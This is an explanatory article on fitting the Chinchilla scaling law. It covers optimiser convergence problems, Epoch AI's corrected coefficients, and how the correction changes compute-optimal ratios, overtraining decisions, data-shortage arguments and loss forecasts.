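In fits of this kind, an optimiser can easily stop too early even when the code is sound. Czech and colleagues generated noise-free data from an invented loss formula with α = 0.465 and β = 0.155, then calculated how sharply the sum of squared errors curves in each direction around the best fit. The steepest curvature was about 3.5 × 10^11 times the flattest. This ratio is called the condition number, and a problem is ill-conditioned when it is very high. The steep directions mostly involved the exponents, and the two flattest were almost entirely A and B. Czech and colleagues argue that an optimiser often meets its stopping rule after making progress on the exponents but before it has settled A and B.

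The figure overstates the difficulty DeepMind's team faced, partly because the two exponents are much further apart in the invented formula than in the Chinchilla data. Much of the imbalance also comes from the units, because adding 1 to A makes little difference when A is several hundred. The team reduced this problem by searching over the logarithms of A and B, but changing the units cannot remove the trade-off between B and β.

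Czech and colleagues avoid the flat directions by searching only over the two exponents, α and β. For any given pair, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares finds their best values in one step. This lowers the condition number in their example to about 11. On noise-free data, the method recovered the coefficients to within about 10^−7 per cent. A standard search over all five coefficients came within about 10^−5 per cent when the team supplied exact formulas for the slopes, so the usual method can work well if the optimiser converges. The shortcut requires squared errors, and *Ambiguous Fits* notes that it does not carry over directly to a Huber loss on logarithms.

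The combination that went wrong in 2022 is still in use. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei define the fitting loss as an average over runs and minimise it with SciPy's L-BFGS-B on default settings, which they describe as common practice. They then measure how far the results are from the true minimum using branch and bound. This method divides the possible coefficients into boxes and calculates a lower bound on the fitting loss in each box. It discards any box that cannot beat the best fit so far and splits the others, until the lowest remaining bound is so close to the best fit's loss that no meaningfully better fit can exist.

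Standard fits from a grid of 3,125 starting points had fitting losses between 2 and 180 per cent above the minimum on four datasets. These were a version of the Chinchilla data with 123 runs at nine compute budgets (Epoch AI used 245 runs), 133 runs from Meta's Llama 3 paper, 149 from a study by Apple and 81 from an open project called Delphi. The text gives no separate percentage for the Chinchilla runs. All the fits were within 10^−5 of the minimum in absolute terms, but a gap that small can still be a large share of the fitting loss, which is why a fixed tolerance works so badly here.

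These results do not show how much of the excess comes from early stopping. An optimiser can also settle in a poor local minimum because of where it started, and on the Llama 3 data a grid of 32 starting points found a better fit than the grid of 3,125. Rerunning the fits with summed losses or tighter tolerances would separate the two causes.

The forecasts would still be uncertain even if the fit fully converged. Mlodozeniec and Frei constructed a synthetic dataset that several curves could fit well, and found two fits with losses within 1 per cent of the minimum. At 300 times the largest training compute in the data, their predictions of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 75. On the four real datasets, they looked for coefficients that fitted at least as well as the standard result, and predictions of the compute needed varied by factors of between 14 and 146.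 Better optimisation would narrow those ranges by ruling out the worse fits, but some of the spread would remain because there is not enough information in the runs to choose between the formulas that are left.

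## What does the correction change for training decisions and forecasts?

The correction doesn't change the usual advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, because that rule came from Approaches 1 and 2. But anyone who used the original Approach 3 formula to divide compute between model size and training data would have trained a model that was too small on too much text.

That mistake wastes a larger share of compute as budgets grow. The wasted share is the part of a compute budget that a developer could have saved by reaching the same loss with the best split between parameters and training tokens. If the corrected formula is right, following the unrounded original coefficients wastes about 11 per cent of the compute at Chinchilla's budget. At 10^26 FLOP, the original coefficients give 92 tokens per parameter, the corrected ones give 16, and the waste is about 23 per cent.

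New training runs also support the rule. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues investigated why Kaplan's team and DeepMind had disagreed. They started with a recipe close to Kaplan's, which gave an exponent a of 0.835, and changed one thing at a time. Counting the compute used by the model's last layer lowered a to 0.706. Shortening the warm-up, the early phase in which the learning rate rises, lowered it to 0.602. Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run's length, which Hoffmann and colleagues had thought was the main difference, lowered it only to 0.571. When they instead kept the learning rate constant after warm-up and tuned the training settings for each model size, a fell to 0.497. At Chinchilla's budget, this final recipe predicts an optimum of 77 billion parameters, or about 17 tokens per parameter.

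The largest compute budget in their grid was over 20,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's, so applying their result at Chinchilla's scale is a long extrapolation. They also tuned their settings on runs at 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favoured that ratio, though they checked and judged the effect to be small. The best ratio also depends on the training data. Besiroglu and colleagues cite DeepSeek's finding that better data favours fewer tokens per parameter.

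### How uncertain is the optimum?

The original interval for a was so narrow that the best split of compute between parameters and training tokens seemed almost certain. With realistic intervals, Besiroglu and colleagues found the corrected fit consistent with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for models trained on 10^26 FLOP or more. At 10^26 FLOP, that range runs from a model with 2 trillion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens to one with 650 billion parameters trained on 26 trillion tokens. The larger model would take about three times as much compute to run.

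The loss is less sensitive to the ratio than this range suggests, because it changes slowly near the optimum. If the best ratio is 16 tokens per parameter, training at 40 wastes about 7 per cent of the compute and training at 4 wastes about 16 per cent. But 16 per cent of 10^26 FLOP is still 27 times the compute used to train Chinchilla, so more small experiments before a run of that size could easily save more compute than they use.

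### Does agreement with Approach 2 confirm the corrected fit?

The corrected fit's agreement with Approaches 1 and 2 is weaker evidence that the fit is right if those approaches are unreliable. In March 2026, Czech and colleagues showed that Approach 2 has its own biases.

Fitting parabolas to loss curves that aren't parabolas causes only a small error on Chinchilla-like data. The choice of model sizes can cause a larger error, since researchers have to guess where each curve's lowest point will be. If their guess is off by the same factor at every compute budget, the exponent comes out right but every predicted optimum shifts by a constant factor. If the guess drifts as the budget grows, the exponent is wrong too, and the error grows as the fit is extrapolated further. Czech and colleagues saw signs of both problems in published plots from DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek.

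They estimated the cost using the runs behind Llama 3, whose largest model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. At that budget, Approach 2 recommended about 60 per cent more tokens than Approach 3. Measured against the Approach 3 fit, following Approach 2 would waste 6.5 per cent of the budget, or about $1.4 million, with a 90 per cent interval of $412,000 to $2.9 million. The two approaches nearly agreed once they removed badly centred runs and budgets with no clear valley.

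The Chinchilla result looks much worse. On the reconstructed data, Approach 2 wasted 37.9 per cent of Chinchilla's budget, or 12.5 per cent after the same filtering. But both figures were calculated by taking an Approach 3 fit to the unfiltered runs as correct, and that fit is doubtful. In a related check on 217 of the runs, Czech and colleagues got values of a between 0.56 and 0.57, the same range that Epoch AI's coefficients give when the five outliers are included. Their coefficients imply only about 6 to 8 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's budget. Some of the 37.9 per cent may therefore be due to the strong effect of a few odd runs on Approach 3.

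The agreement is weak evidence because it depends on which runs are included and on a comparison method with known biases. The better reasons to prefer the corrected coefficients are that the optimiser finished its search and that they fit the runs more closely. Porian and colleagues provide more useful support for the 20-to-1 rule, since they trained new models and found each optimum by interpolating between runs instead of fitting parabolas.

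### Does the formula extrapolate?

Even well-fitted coefficients can mislead if the runs are too alike. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, studied what happens when researchers train every model at the same ratio k. Substituting D = kN into the formula gives

L = E + A/N^α + (B/k^β)/N^β

If α and β are equal and every run uses the same ratio k of training tokens to parameters, the last two terms of the loss formula merge into (A + B/k^α)/N^α. The runs then determine the sum in brackets but not A and B separately. Many pairs of A and B fit the runs equally well but predict different losses at any other ratio.

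When the formula is fitted to runs at a single ratio of tokens to parameters, A and B are still poorly determined if α and β are close but not equal. The condition number for the pair grows as 1/(α − β)². The gap between the exponents is 0.054 in the original fit and 0.018 in the corrected one, so the condition number is about nine times larger with the corrected values.

Kricheli and colleagues also trained about 1,900 small models. They compared fits to runs at 12 ratios between 1 and 5 with fits to a grid that varied model size and data independently. The grid fits predicted held-out losses better in 97.3 per cent of comparisons. For models trained on Wikipedia, one pair of fits gave values of 0.36 and 0.68 for a. However, these models had at most 77 million parameters, and on ten public sets of runs from other groups, fits to grid-like designs predicted better only half the time.

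DeepMind's runs pass the test comfortably, with ratios from 0.04 to 341. So poor coverage doesn't explain the original error and isn't a strong objection to the corrected fit.

A different worry is that the formula has the wrong shape. It adds the parameter and data penalties, so the benefit of more data doesn't depend on the model's size. Videau and colleagues let the two interact by raising their sum to a power k:

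L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. On a public set of 404 runs called Farseer, the best k was about 0.41. Extrapolated from these runs to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the Chinchilla formula gave an optimum of about 380 tokens per parameter, while the new formula and two estimates that assumed no formula gave 20 to 40. On the team's own runs, the new formula's optimal ratio rose with compute, so it doesn't always give a lower ratio at scale.

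On DeepMind's runs, k was 0.77 and adding the interaction barely improved the predictions, so there is little sign that omitting it distorts the corrected fit. But a developer who fits the standard formula to other data could get a ratio wrong by a factor of ten. Mlodozeniec and Frei's finding that nearly equal fits can extrapolate very differently is another reason for caution.

### How a loss forecast changes

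The correction matters more for predicting the loss than for choosing how to split compute between parameters and data. At the optimum, N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), so the parameter penalty A/N^α and the data penalty both shrink as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The exponent αβ/(α+β) is 0.155 in the original fit, so tenfold compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.155) = 0.70. In the corrected fit, the exponent is 0.178 and the multiplier is 10^(−0.178) = 0.66.

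The table starts from Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and assumes that developers spend any extra compute optimally.

| | Original fit, unrounded | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Chinchilla's reducible loss | 0.227 | 0.157 |
| Chinchilla's predicted loss | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Reducible loss removed by 10 times the compute | 30% | 34% |
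| Predicted loss with 10 times the compute | 1.850 | 1.921 |
| Predicted loss with 1,000 times the compute | 1.770 | 1.863 |

Under the corrected fit, each increase in compute removes a larger fraction of the reducible loss, but the irreducible loss is higher. There is less reducible loss to remove, so the first tenfold increase in compute beyond Chinchilla's lowers the loss by about 0.05 instead of 0.07. The corrected fit predicts that a model with ten times Chinchilla's compute would only reach the loss that the original fit predicted for Chinchilla.

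The correction can greatly increase the compute predicted to reach a target loss. Reaching a loss of 1.85 would take 10 times Chinchilla's compute under the original fit and about 6,000 times under the corrected fit. A loss of 1.80 would take about 120 times Chinchilla's compute under the original fit and is impossible under the corrected one.

The figure of 6,000 is too uncertain to take literally, because the target is only 0.033 above the corrected floor and the floor has a standard error of 0.03. The floor also depends on the formula. On the reconstructed runs, Videau and colleagues got a floor of 1.91 with the Chinchilla formula and 1.85 with their own. They point out that when no run comes close to the floor, the data determine the total loss but not how much of it is irreducible.

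### Training past the optimum

In April 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues warned that many results based on the old coefficients might need revising, including some of Epoch AI's own. Their examples include studies of carbon emissions and benchmark scores, and the design of TeenyTinyLlama, a small open model. The old coefficients were used most directly to decide how far to train a model past the compute-optimal point.

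Developers train smaller models on more tokens than is compute-optimal because smaller models take less compute to run. Running a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token, so with enough use, the savings can eventually exceed the extra training compute. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. Of the three Chinchilla approaches, only Approach 3 can predict the loss of such a model.

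Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, used the original coefficients to find the cheapest model for a given loss and amount of use. They minimised

6ND + 2N × D_use

where D_use is the number of tokens the model processes after training, while holding L(N, D) fixed. In one example, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and expects 10 trillion tokens of use. They recommended a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which would cut total compute by 28 per cent.

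Solving this problem with the unrounded original coefficients gives about 330 tokens per parameter. The corrected coefficients give about 210, lowering the recommended amount of training text. But the correction strengthens the case for departing from the compute-optimal split, because it raises the predicted saving from about 27 to 43 per cent. Under the corrected fit, the compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model is trained on 0.6 trillion tokens instead of 1.7 trillion, so the cost of running it makes up more of the total.

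Sardana and colleagues kept the old coefficients in the later version of their paper, although it cites the replication's criticism of the rounding and the narrow intervals. Their broader conclusion still holds, and it may be stronger when measured in money than in operations, because chips work far less efficiently when generating text than during training. They calculated that, with 2 trillion tokens of use, a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model needs only 1.3 per cent more operations than the model that needs the fewest, but costs 36 per cent more than the cheapest one.

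The later version also tests the formula directly by training 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling even at the highest ratio, which only the smallest model reached. But when fitted only to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter, the formula overestimated the benefit of further data. Including all the runs raised β from 0.13 to 0.24 and E from 0.17 to 1.45, but the formula still fitted the smallest model's longest runs poorly.

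Epoch AI's correction moves β and E in the same direction. For a model with the size and data of the small Llama 3, the predicted loss is above that of a compute-optimal model with the same training compute by 0.033 under the original formula and 0.054 under the corrected one. Extra training is still worthwhile for a heavily used model, but it lowers the loss by less than the original fit suggested. Both estimates extrapolate well beyond the range of DeepMind's runs.

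### Running out of data

In 2022, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist used the fitted formula to argue, in *chinchilla's wild implications*, that data was becoming the main limit on language models.

With the corrected coefficients, an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens has a predicted loss of 1.949, lower than Chinchilla's 1.974. The printed coefficients make the case for training on more data look very strong because they reverse this order, giving 1.941 for the infinitely large model and 1.937 for Chinchilla. Rounding caused the reversal, since the unrounded original coefficients also give the infinitely large model a slightly lower loss.

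The correction also reduces the amount of text needed for compute-optimal training. At 10^26 FLOP, the printed formula gives an optimum of about 50 trillion tokens and the corrected one about 16 trillion. This makes a shortage of text less urgent, but the optimal amount still roughly triples with every tenfold increase in compute, and training past the optimum takes more. Besiroglu and colleagues named the post among the affected work but did not recalculate its conclusions.

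### The compute needed to automate research

Epoch AI had used the old coefficients for a much longer extrapolation. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed a way to put an upper bound on the compute needed to automate a task. They asked how much training a model would need before a trained expert could not distinguish its behaviour from a human's over a long period. Epoch AI applied this method to research and development.

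The reducible loss measures how much evidence each token of human text gives an ideal judge that a human, not the model, wrote it. As this loss falls, the judge needs a longer sample to tell which of them wrote it.

The correction lowers compute bounds based on reducible loss, although it makes a fixed total loss harder to reach. Reaching a reducible loss of 0.01 takes about 3 × 10^32 FLOP under the original fit and about 3 × 10^30 under the corrected one. Even the lower figure is 5 million times Chinchilla's compute, so large an extrapolation that the direction of the change is more credible than its size.

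Epoch AI also built a model of AI timelines on this framework. A lower compute requirement would make its predicted dates earlier if the other inputs stayed the same. Besiroglu and colleagues listed the upper bound among the affected results when they announced the replication, but they gave no revised figure.

### Loss and capability

All these calculations concern pretraining loss, and a developer cannot tell from a lower loss which tasks a model can do. Porian and colleagues describe this as a general limitation of compute-optimal scaling, and note that most of the abilities people care about do not appear in models as small as theirs.

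Sardana and colleagues did find that loss closely tracked average performance on a broad set of tests, and that the same reduction in loss improved accuracy more when loss was already lower. A difference of 0.05 in loss could therefore matter a great deal in practice. But their largest model had 6 billion parameters, and the small models did little better than chance on many of the tests, so the relationship could be quite different for individual skills or much larger models.
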